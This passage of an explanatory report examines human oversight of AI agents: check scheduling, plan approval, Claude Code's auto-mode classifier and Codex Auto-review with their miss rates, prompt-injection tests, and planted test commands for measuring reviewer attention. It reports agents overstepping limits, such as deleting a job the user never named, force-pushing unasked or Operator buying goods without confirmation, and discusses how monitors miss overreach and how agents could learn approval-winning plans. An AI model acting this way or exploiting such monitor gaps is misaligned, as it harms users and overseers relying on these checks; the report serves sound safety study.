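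The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The four t values are the times to confirm the work, inspect one step, explain a correction and redo one step. B(k) is the expected time to finish from step k with the best choice of later checks. If each step has the same probability p of being correct, then P(no error) is p^(j − i), and P(first error at m) is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). A program starts at the last step and works backward, choosing the j that gives the shortest expected time at each point.

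A simpler illustration is an image-editing task with 12 steps. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulations allows 10 seconds to confirm the work, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. The table compares one check at the end with checks after steps 4, 8 and 12. It omits the time the agent needs to do the task once and the time to explain the correction, which are the same either way.

| First error | One check at the end | Three checks |
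| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Step 3 | 129 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Step 12 | 66 seconds | 62 seconds |

Extra checks save a lot of time when the agent goes wrong early, make little difference when it goes wrong late, and waste time when it makes no mistake. The best number of checks therefore depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' method schedules a check at nearly every step when the agent gets 70 percent of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it gets 99 percent right.

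An agent's overall accuracy doesn't by itself determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Perhaps the second system's errors were easier to predict, so reviewers could concentrate on the work most likely to be wrong.

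### The study of 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the recommended points and once with a single check at the end.

The recommended checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5 percent). People spent more time confirming, but less time finding errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. As in the illustration, the benefit depended on where the error was. The checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81 percent) preferred the extra checks, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

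This result is encouraging because it shows that people don't dislike every interruption. But the time saved would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Each person did six trials with an error and only one without, so there is little data on runs in which the extra checks are wasted. Sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still welcome the checks after a week.

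The exact timing of the checks may not matter much. In further simulations, Zhou and colleagues placed the checks at random. With the best average number of random checks, the task took only slightly longer than with their own schedule. A company that can't estimate every step's accuracy could probably get most of the benefit from a sensible number of evenly spaced checks.

### Saving time or preventing harm

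Turan recommends checking an agent some of the time rather than always or never, as do Zhou and colleagues, but they are solving different problems. Turan looks for the escalation rate that lets through the fewest dangerous actions, and does not count the reviewer's time. Zhou and colleagues look for the fastest way to finish a task correctly, and count an error only as the time lost in finding and fixing it.

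This can lead to opposite advice about a reliable agent. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right on a 16-step task, so about 15 percent of runs contain an error. The quickest schedule has a single check at the end. That is reasonable if the errors are badly cropped photographs. But if the ninth step deletes a database, the database may be gone before the check, so a person needs to see the deletion before it happens, however accurate the agent usually is.

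Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. People in their study also wanted more checks for an elaborate trip than for groceries. A company could therefore use time to decide when to check work it can redo, and potential harm to decide which actions must wait for approval.

Zhou and colleagues also assume, not quite correctly, that people always recognize an error when they check and that they never tire. In 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the person failed to identify an error. Some saw that something was off but expected the agent to fix it later. If people miss errors at a check, the agent builds on work that they have wrongly confirmed, and the next diagnosis starts too late to find the original mistake.

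### Several actions in one prompt

An agent can also ask less often by putting several actions in one prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a system called IsolateGPT that groups related actions this way, with the aim of still showing every action.

Batching commands changes what the reviewer notices. If 1 command in 500 is dangerous, about 1 in 50 batches of ten contains one, so the reviewer has more reason to expect a dangerous command. Seeing related steps together could also help in cases like Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, if the batch showed the agent copying the raw rows as well as e-mailing them.

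But batching ten commands into one prompt makes a bad one easier to overlook, and a single "Yes" approves all ten. If the reviewer can't reject commands individually, they also have to choose between approving one they doubt and holding up nine they want. Batching may not save much attention either, because ten commands take about as long to read in one prompt as in ten. It helps mainly if people tire of interruptions rather than reading. Turan's formula doesn't show whether batching saves attention, because it doesn't specify whether a batch of ten counts as one review or ten.

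Batching also works only when the agent can propose several actions before carrying out any of them. A programming agent often needs the result of one command before it can choose the next. Running the whole batch in a sandbox first, as Caper does with single commands, would solve this problem, but not for e-mails or payments.

### Approving the whole plan

Approving a plan takes even less attention, because one approval can cover an entire task. Wang and colleagues cite Devin, a programming agent that asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. A misunderstanding is still easy to fix at that stage, and Claude Code users do reject plans much more often than commands.

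People can still be poor judges of plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. The agent's original plans were good for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Depending on the group, 75 to 97 percent of people had the right level of trust in the good plans, but only 3 to 27 percent did in the flawed ones. Most people apparently trusted any plan that looked plausible.

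Some groups could also edit the plans, which slightly improved the worst plan but made all three good ones worse. People may have taken the option to edit as a sign that something needed changing. Having that option also increased mental demand and frustration.

In one of the tasks, the plan correctly told the agent to select a suitable itinerary, but the agent usually selected one that didn't match the request. When people could not intervene while the agent worked, 3 to 6 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 22 or 23 percent when they could. Reading the plan more carefully would not have helped, because the agent made the mistake later. Most people also missed the mistake when they had the chance to step in.

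Agents may not follow the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave three AI models their own plans and checked whether they carried out the steps in order. On programming tasks, the models did so in only 12 to 25 percent of runs. They did best on one set of web tasks, at 42 to 68 percent. They followed longer plans less often, and almost never carried out programming plans of more than ten steps as written.

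Many of these departures were probably harmless, or even sensible responses to something the agent discovered. But the test also missed some that would worry a reviewer, because it allowed extra actions between the planned steps. An agent could delete a database the plan never mentioned and still pass.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that hold an agent to its plan more firmly by controlling the order of the work instead of leaving it to the model. This raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent on a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36 to 44 percent on programming tasks. Such a program is an interlock in Norman's sense. It can ensure that the agent selects an itinerary before booking it, but not that it selects the right one. For a booking that the customer can't cancel, someone still has to see the chosen flight before the agent pays for it.

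## Which actions should need a person at all?

When an agent is about to pay for a flight that the customer can't cancel, it is worth asking a person first. Most agent actions carry much less risk, and asking for approval every time the agent opens a file would waste the reviewer's attention. Current products therefore let some actions run, block others by rule, have software check some before they run, and ask a person about the rest.

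*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends much the same order as Claude Code's rules, with prohibitions first and a person deciding whatever no rule settles. Claude Code and Codex can now put an AI reviewer between the rules and the person, so very few actions reach a person.

### Reversibility, reach and request

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The damage depends largely on whether an action affects only the developer's own work or also affects colleagues or people outside the company. It also matters whether the user specifically asked for the action or the agent chose it to finish the task.

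A programming agent might edit a file in the project, force push to a shared branch, or send customer data to someone outside the company. A shared branch is a series of saved changes that several programmers add to. An ordinary push adds new changes to the branch, but a force push replaces the branch with the agent's version and can remove colleagues' recent work.

| | Edit a project file | Force-push to a shared branch | Send customer data outside |
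| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, with version control | Often, if someone still has the lost changes | No |
| Whom does it affect? | The developer | Everyone who uses the branch | Customers |
| Is the user's request enough? | The task already implies it | Yes, if the user names the branch | No |
| What Claude Code's auto mode does | Lets it run | Blocks it unless the user has named it | Never approves it, unless the destination is one the company trusts |

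The request matters most for the force push, because programmers sometimes have good reason to replace a branch and may know that nobody else has added to it. According to Anthropic, telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. Norman complained that people faced with a confirmation think about the action and hardly at all about its object. Here they have to name the object in their own words before the action can run.

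A developer's request shouldn't be enough for an agent to send customer data, because the developer would bear little of the harm. The company can decide in advance which recipients it trusts, or have someone responsible for the data approve each transfer.

Whether an action needs a person depends on what it could affect, not only on what kind of action it is. Editing the file that sets the agent's own permissions is as easy to undo as any other edit, but it could affect everything the agent does afterward, so auto mode has a rule against it.

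### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind. It first applies the user's rules, but ignores the very broad ones that many users had written, such as a rule that allows every command starting with "python". Next, it lets Claude read files and edit most files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, which is a separate AI model.

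The classifier, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, works in two steps. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision and blocks uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching it. But the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer also sees tool results and the agent's messages to the user. This gives it more context but also exposes it to any planted instructions or persuasion they contain.

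Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one case from the company's internal log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The job could have belonged to someone else, so auto mode would block the deletion.

In March, auto mode's list of blocked actions included pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, but by November Anthropic allowed this by default. Auto mode still blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and the release of new code to a live service unless the user has specifically authorized it. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

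After a block, the agent normally receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, and no person is involved. Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be chance. If the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions at random, it would block all three in about one of every 16 million sets of three harmless actions. More plausibly, the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks a fact about the user's systems. Anthropic says it is usually the second. That makes the prompt harder to judge, because a developer who has seen several false alarms has good reason to expect another.

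### How often is the classifier wrong?

Anthropic's first published error rates, from March, show what the second step gains and what it costs.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

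The second step removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. Anthropic accepted more risk to avoid interrupting the agent's work.

The 17 percent figure is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to catch.

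In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not asked for a force push, though an agent might use one for this. Software can often check whether a file has a saved copy or who can see a branch, but it is harder to establish what the user meant. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes the problem and does more good than harm.

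False alarms will still outnumber real catches if dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 500 is dangerous, 10,000 actions will include 20 dangerous ones. At the March error rates, the classifier would block about 17 of those, along with about 40 harmless actions. A person who had to review all 57 blocks would find that seven in ten were mistakes, and might start to dismiss them the way Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings. Returning blocked actions to the agent avoids this, because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

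Later results look better, although the tests were different. In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier had stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught.

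For another test in the same announcement, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to plant malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average when those models ran with permission checks switched off. The models were resisting nearly all the attacks without the classifier's help, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

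The same test gives clearer evidence that OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may be lower.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Error rates on test cases don't show whether auto mode causes less harm in real work than manual approval does. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect who chose each mode or what they used it for.

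The difference could also have come from how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 of them contained serious harm, and the system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent. If it flagged 2,600 auto mode sessions, the rate would be 2.4 percent. Auto mode would look much safer even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions.

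The safety system might well flag more auto mode sessions because the agent does more in them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Longer stretches of work also give the agent more chances to cause harm, which would make auto mode look worse. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

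The grading is also a problem because an AI model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, and the classifier's most common mistake in March was in a similar judgment. If the grader also treated "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, it would leave out some of the harms that auto mode lets through.

A fairer test would assign willing users to one mode or the other at random, then have people who didn't know the mode grade a random sample of all their sessions. Until someone does this, the comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't establish that auto mode is more than twice as safe.

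In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. It also advises reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand.

### Where other products stop

Codex sorts actions mainly by whether they leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, and network access is off by default. A person reviews requests to leave the sandbox unless the user has chosen Auto-review.

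Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, people would have had to approve or deny all 720.

This reviewer also makes mistakes. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. As a safeguard, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

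Other products decide when to ask for approval by the type of action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for agents that companies build in ChatGPT, though the agent's builder can change it. Rules like these are easy to understand and enforce. But they require the same approval for a calendar reminder as for an e-mail to every customer, so they may produce many prompts that aren't worth reading.

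Asking only about important actions avoids this, but someone or something has to decide what is important. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's agent mode asks for confirmation before "high-impact actions", refuses some tasks, and requires the user to watch it on certain websites. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had a similar rule, which depended on the agent recognizing that it should ask. The NZ Herald reported in 2025 that Operator bought eggs without asking, and that OpenAI admitted it had fallen short of its safeguards.

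OpenAI's newer rule for purchases leaves less to the agent. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

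The scan is a better forcing function than a "Yes" button in that it ties the approval to a particular person, but it doesn't show whether that person has read the total. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the rule may not last.

For other actions, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules set by the user and a separate check before a dot acts. Many of these actions are minor. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now 300 dollars cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. A mistaken request would probably cause only some embarrassment, so this user might reasonably let the dot send the next one without asking.

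Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, leaves developers more of the work of deciding which actions need a person. An agent can ask the user to confirm an action, or it can hand control back so that a person can correct the details or add information first. The second option is useful when the agent has chosen the right action but the wrong date or amount, since a yes or no can't correct those details.

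Some of Anthropic's customers have added their own exceptions to auto mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. At the software company Gusto, an engineer checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers for the article, but even they keep a person involved when an action affects other people or a live service.

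### Protection that doesn't depend on attention

A sandbox is a lockout in Norman's sense, and it doesn't become less effective over a long day, as a human reviewer can. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox let about 93 percent of actions proceed without individual review by a human or an AI.

Huang and Zhou recommend several such limits, one inside another. A company might restrict which files an agent can reach, then which websites, then how many requests it can make and how much it can spend. If a tired reviewer approves a bad purchase, a 50-dollar spending limit still caps the loss.

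Sandboxes take work to maintain, though. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs its own configuration and that giving the agent network access weakens the isolation. If the sandbox is too tight, the agent can't do its job and users are tempted to turn the sandbox off. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex reach the sites it expects to need, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. When too many ordinary actions still need review, OpenAI recommends narrow changes to the sandbox boundary so that the reviewer doesn't keep approving the same harmless requests.

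Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on whether it can be undone. Claude Code can let an agent edit project files without asking because version control lets the developer inspect the changes later and restore the old version. A company could treat force pushes more like edits if its server kept a copy of every replaced branch for a month. A bad force push would then cause some delay and confusion, but nobody would lose work.

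Software can also check whether a particular action is reversible. Some commands discard any changes that the developer hasn't saved to version control, so they are harmless only when there are no such changes. Before running one of these commands, Claude Code looks for such changes and tells the classifier whether there are any.

If an agent sends customer data outside the company, restoring a backup won't undo the disclosure, because the recipient still has the data. The company can prevent this by limiting where the agent can send data or which records it can read. If the agent needs both the records and an outside connection to do its job, a person may have to approve what it sends.

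### The irony of automation

Supporters of this kind of sorting argue that it lets people concentrate on the few decisions that need them. A reviewer who sees three requests in 10,000 actions, rather than 720, can spend ten minutes on each. Dangerous requests would also make up a larger share of those the reviewer sees, which would probably make them easier to catch.

The opposite argument goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

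Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve plans because they are confidently worded and easy to skim, agents could learn to produce more plans like that, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a long task already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder job. The evidence for lasting damage is also still thin. It includes developers' own accounts and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with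 AI, a task quite unlike deciding whether to allow a shell command.

Bringing back the prompts wouldn't restore much of the lost practice anyway. A developer who approves "npm test" for the fiftieth time learns almost nothing about judging a dangerous command. People develop that judgment mainly by doing the work themselves, and they lose the practice when an agent takes over, whether or not it asks permission. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also support limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks people only when it needs their judgment. Their position is compatible with sorting actions by risk.

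But fewer prompts leave people somewhat less aware of what the agent is doing. A developer who has read each command, even quickly, may remember that the agent switched to the production database an hour ago. Someone called in after the agent has been blocked three times in a row has to work this out from the prompt, perhaps while running several other agents.

The reviewer also needs to know what a normal action looks like. A company that lets agents handle all its database changes could have each reviewer make one by hand every month. That would take an hour or two and give them something to compare the agent's next request with.

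## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still review?

When a company sends only a few actions to a person, it depends heavily on that person reading them, but the approval log doesn't show whether they did. The company can search its records for indirect signs of attention or test reviewers with a bad action that can't take effect.

### Signs of attention

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these signs can mislead, and reviewers can easily fake all of them once they know their employer is watching.

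| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer could hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complicated actions take no longer to approve than simple ones | The reviewer wrote the script and knows what it does | Leave the prompt open for a minute before answering |
| The reviewer hardly ever rejects or edits anything | Nearly all the proposals are fine | Reject a harmless command now and then |
| The reviewer stops asking for evidence before serious actions | The prompt already shows everything they need | Open the log and close it again |

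A developer who spends two seconds on "npm test" and two seconds on an unfamiliar 40-line script probably hasn't read the script. A long delay is much weaker evidence of whether anyone read the request, because the request may have waited in a queue, as Yu and colleagues suspected in their study of pull requests.

A reviewer's rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, recommends comparing the two rates. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. This is true only over many prompts. If 1 prompt in 500 deserves refusal, the chance that 100 prompts contain none is 82 percent, and a perfect reviewer would then approve them all. The chance of finding none falls to 5 percent only after about 1,500 prompts.

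Spot checks have the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. But at that rate, if a senior engineer rechecks 100 approvals, only about one such audit in five will include a dangerous action, even if the reviewer reads nothing.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests an audit that doesn't depend on finding an error. The company picks some completed tasks and asks reviewers to explain what happened, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have intervened. These explanations are difficult to fake, but the audit partly tests memory, and a reviewer who studies the records beforehand could do well without having read the original prompts.

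### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports have a more direct method, called threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 percent of them. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If so, the screener inspects the bag again with the fake weapon removed. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

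Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of catching the item.

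So the scores reflect a real ability but overstate it. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than in the planted tests. An organisation shouldn't assume that a reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted tests will catch 90 percent of real dangers.

One reason is that some fakes are easy to spot. A projected bomb, for example, may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found such flaws in about one image in six (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). They estimate that without poorly aligned fakes, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of planted items instead of 11.7 percent. The effect is small, but it could be larger for commands, because a developer would immediately recognise a planted command that mentions a folder the project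 doesn't have.

### Do planted tests make people look harder?

Planted tests can help reviewers catch more bad items as well as measure their attention, because the tests make bad items less rare and people miss fewer of the things they see more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for a letter among similar shapes. In all four, students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in planted ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In the last experiment, the detection rate rose from 69 to 74 percent.

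In the last experiment, planted targets could also help even when the students got no feedback. Becker and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit mainly to the students' sense that targets were more common. Feedback still seemed useful, particularly for the kind of target planted less often.

The main limitation is that planting one kind of target didn't help people find other kinds. Students who were looking for both Ts and Os, when only Ts were planted, got no better at finding real Os. If the same is true of commands, a company that plants only database deletions may train its reviewers to look for deletions without helping them notice a command that sends a password outside the company.

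The experiments also used many planted targets. In the last three, these made up a quarter of the images the students saw and doubled the share of images with a target from 20 to 40 percent. If 1 in 500 of an agent's prompts is dangerous, adding ten planted tests to those 500 raises the share of dangerous-looking prompts to only about 2 percent. Raising it to 10 percent would take about 54 planted tests for every real danger. At ten seconds per prompt, the tests would add only nine minutes to the 83 needed to read the real prompts, but few developers would put up with that many tests.

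Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at real airports with threat image projection than at those without it. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways. The US government also classifies its performance data, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works in the US.

### Planting a test at an approval gate

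Suppose an agent is about to delete old test data. The testing software holds the real command and shows the reviewer a plausible bad one instead, such as deleting the production customer table. As in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only the displayed text changes. The software then reveals the test, explains the danger, and shows the real command in a new prompt. Airport screeners also have to look at the bag again after a test, because they haven't yet properly inspected its real contents.

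A few details could make this test harmful. If the reviewer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the software must not save a rule that allows the fake command. If the reviewer says no, the agent shouldn't receive the refusal, or it may abandon a good plan. The reviewer also needs to know that the agent didn't propose the deletion, since otherwise they will trust the agent less for no reason.

An organisation should first check the gate itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracing an action from start to finish to see whether a rejection blocks every route and whether a changed action needs a new approval. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit. The guide warns that a test is an incident if its bad action can reach production, so the organisation should run this check on a copy of the system.

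When a reviewer refuses a command that wasn't a test, the software should show that the command was real, because someone needs to find out why the agent proposed it. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake weapon.

Planted tests also cause some resentment. Airport screeners know about the tests, and finding weapons is their job, but a developer trying to finish a feature may see the same test as a trap set by the employer, especially if the result appears in a performance review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers can use the data for other purposes. A company could reduce the resentment by announcing the tests, showing each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, and giving managers the team's average.

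Reviewers who expect tests may also refuse more good actions. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task was to tell a T from an L, which is much easier than telling a dangerous script from a safe one. The company can't detect this problem by planting dangers, so it should also check a sample of refusals, which takes fairly little work because there are so few of them.

### How much does one person's score show?

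Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted tests. If the tests are equally difficult and the reviewer has a fixed chance p of catching each one, the probability of catching exactly k out of n is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, which is the 95 percent interval. A rate outside that range would make the result very surprising. If the rate were lower, the reviewer would catch ten or more tests less than 2.5 percent of the time. If it were higher, they would catch ten or fewer less than 2.5 percent of the time.

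| Tests caught | Plausible detection rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% |

The first two intervals overlap a lot, so a company can't conclude that someone who catches 14 tests is better than someone who catches 10. More tests would help, but if 2 percent of prompts are tests and a developer sees 50 prompts a day, it takes four weeks to collect 20 results and 20 weeks to collect 100.

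Buser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the airport data. They needed about 100 tests per screener before 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. If a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend at least 80 percent, which took an average of 214 tests. As scores rose over the four years, the differences between screeners shrank, so the airport needed more tests to tell them apart.

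Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a reasonable response to one miss because it does no harm if the miss was bad luck. Disciplining a reviewer for one miss would be unreasonable, since even someone who catches 90 percent of dangers has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one of 20 tests.

Scores are more useful for a whole team than for one reviewer. If 20 people take 20 tests each, the company has 400 results, enough to estimate the team's average to within about five percentage points. It could then check whether a new prompt design helps, or whether reviewers do worse late in the day.

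### Proposals for banks and AI companies

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard way for a bank to document what an agent may do and how the bank knows the agent's limits work. It distinguishes agents that need a person's approval for every material action from more independent ones that ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. One example of the first kind is an agent that fills in loan applications and pauses before each change to the bank's records.

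Under this proposal, a bank can't put an agent in the first group just by switching on an approval prompt. It also needs logs showing that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people approve by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as the more independent kind, regardless of its settings.

Hsu and colleagues also describe "habituation testing", in which the bank occasionally inserts a wrong but harmless proposal and intercepts it before it takes effect. At the loan agent's gate, this could be an income of 84,000 dollars for an applicant whose payslip shows 48,000. The draft gives no trial results, but because of the reclassification, a bank that fails the test would have to justify the agent's independence or improve the review.

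*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes something similar for AI companies that use agents in their own research. These companies rely mostly on AI monitors, which flag suspicious activity for people to examine. At Anthropic, for example, monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people read about 50. Testing only those readers would miss most of the problem, because they can't catch flaws that never reach them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant flaws across all the agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

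The November 2026 report says that companies have used planted tests on the monitors, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people behind them. It also warns that planted tests probably overstate real detection, since people act differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did plant a command in an approval prompt, but only once per tester, so it couldn't show whether regular tests would keep people alert.

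### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend changing reviewers' working conditions by enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and ensuring that the person who approves an action isn't the one who benefits from it. These measures work even if reviewers don't notice that they're tired, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on people who supervise agents.

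Airport security is again the best precedent for breaks. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research center, cites a field study in which performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. But a developer who answers a prompt every few minutes between other tasks may benefit more from fewer interruptions than from breaks.

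Rotating reviewers brings in someone who isn't yet used to the agent. Yu and colleagues also recommend it, along with a second review whenever one reviewer has approved a long series of changes. But the new reviewer hasn't seen the agent's earlier steps, so the handover has to cover the important ones.

A colleague with no stake in the result can reject a request more easily than the developer, who has an interest in approving it, provided that the company doesn't judge the colleague by how many requests they clear. But the colleague will usually know less about the project and has to be available. A company with five developers can realistically have a colleague review a production deletion, but not every shell command.

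### Does a reflexive click satisfy the law?

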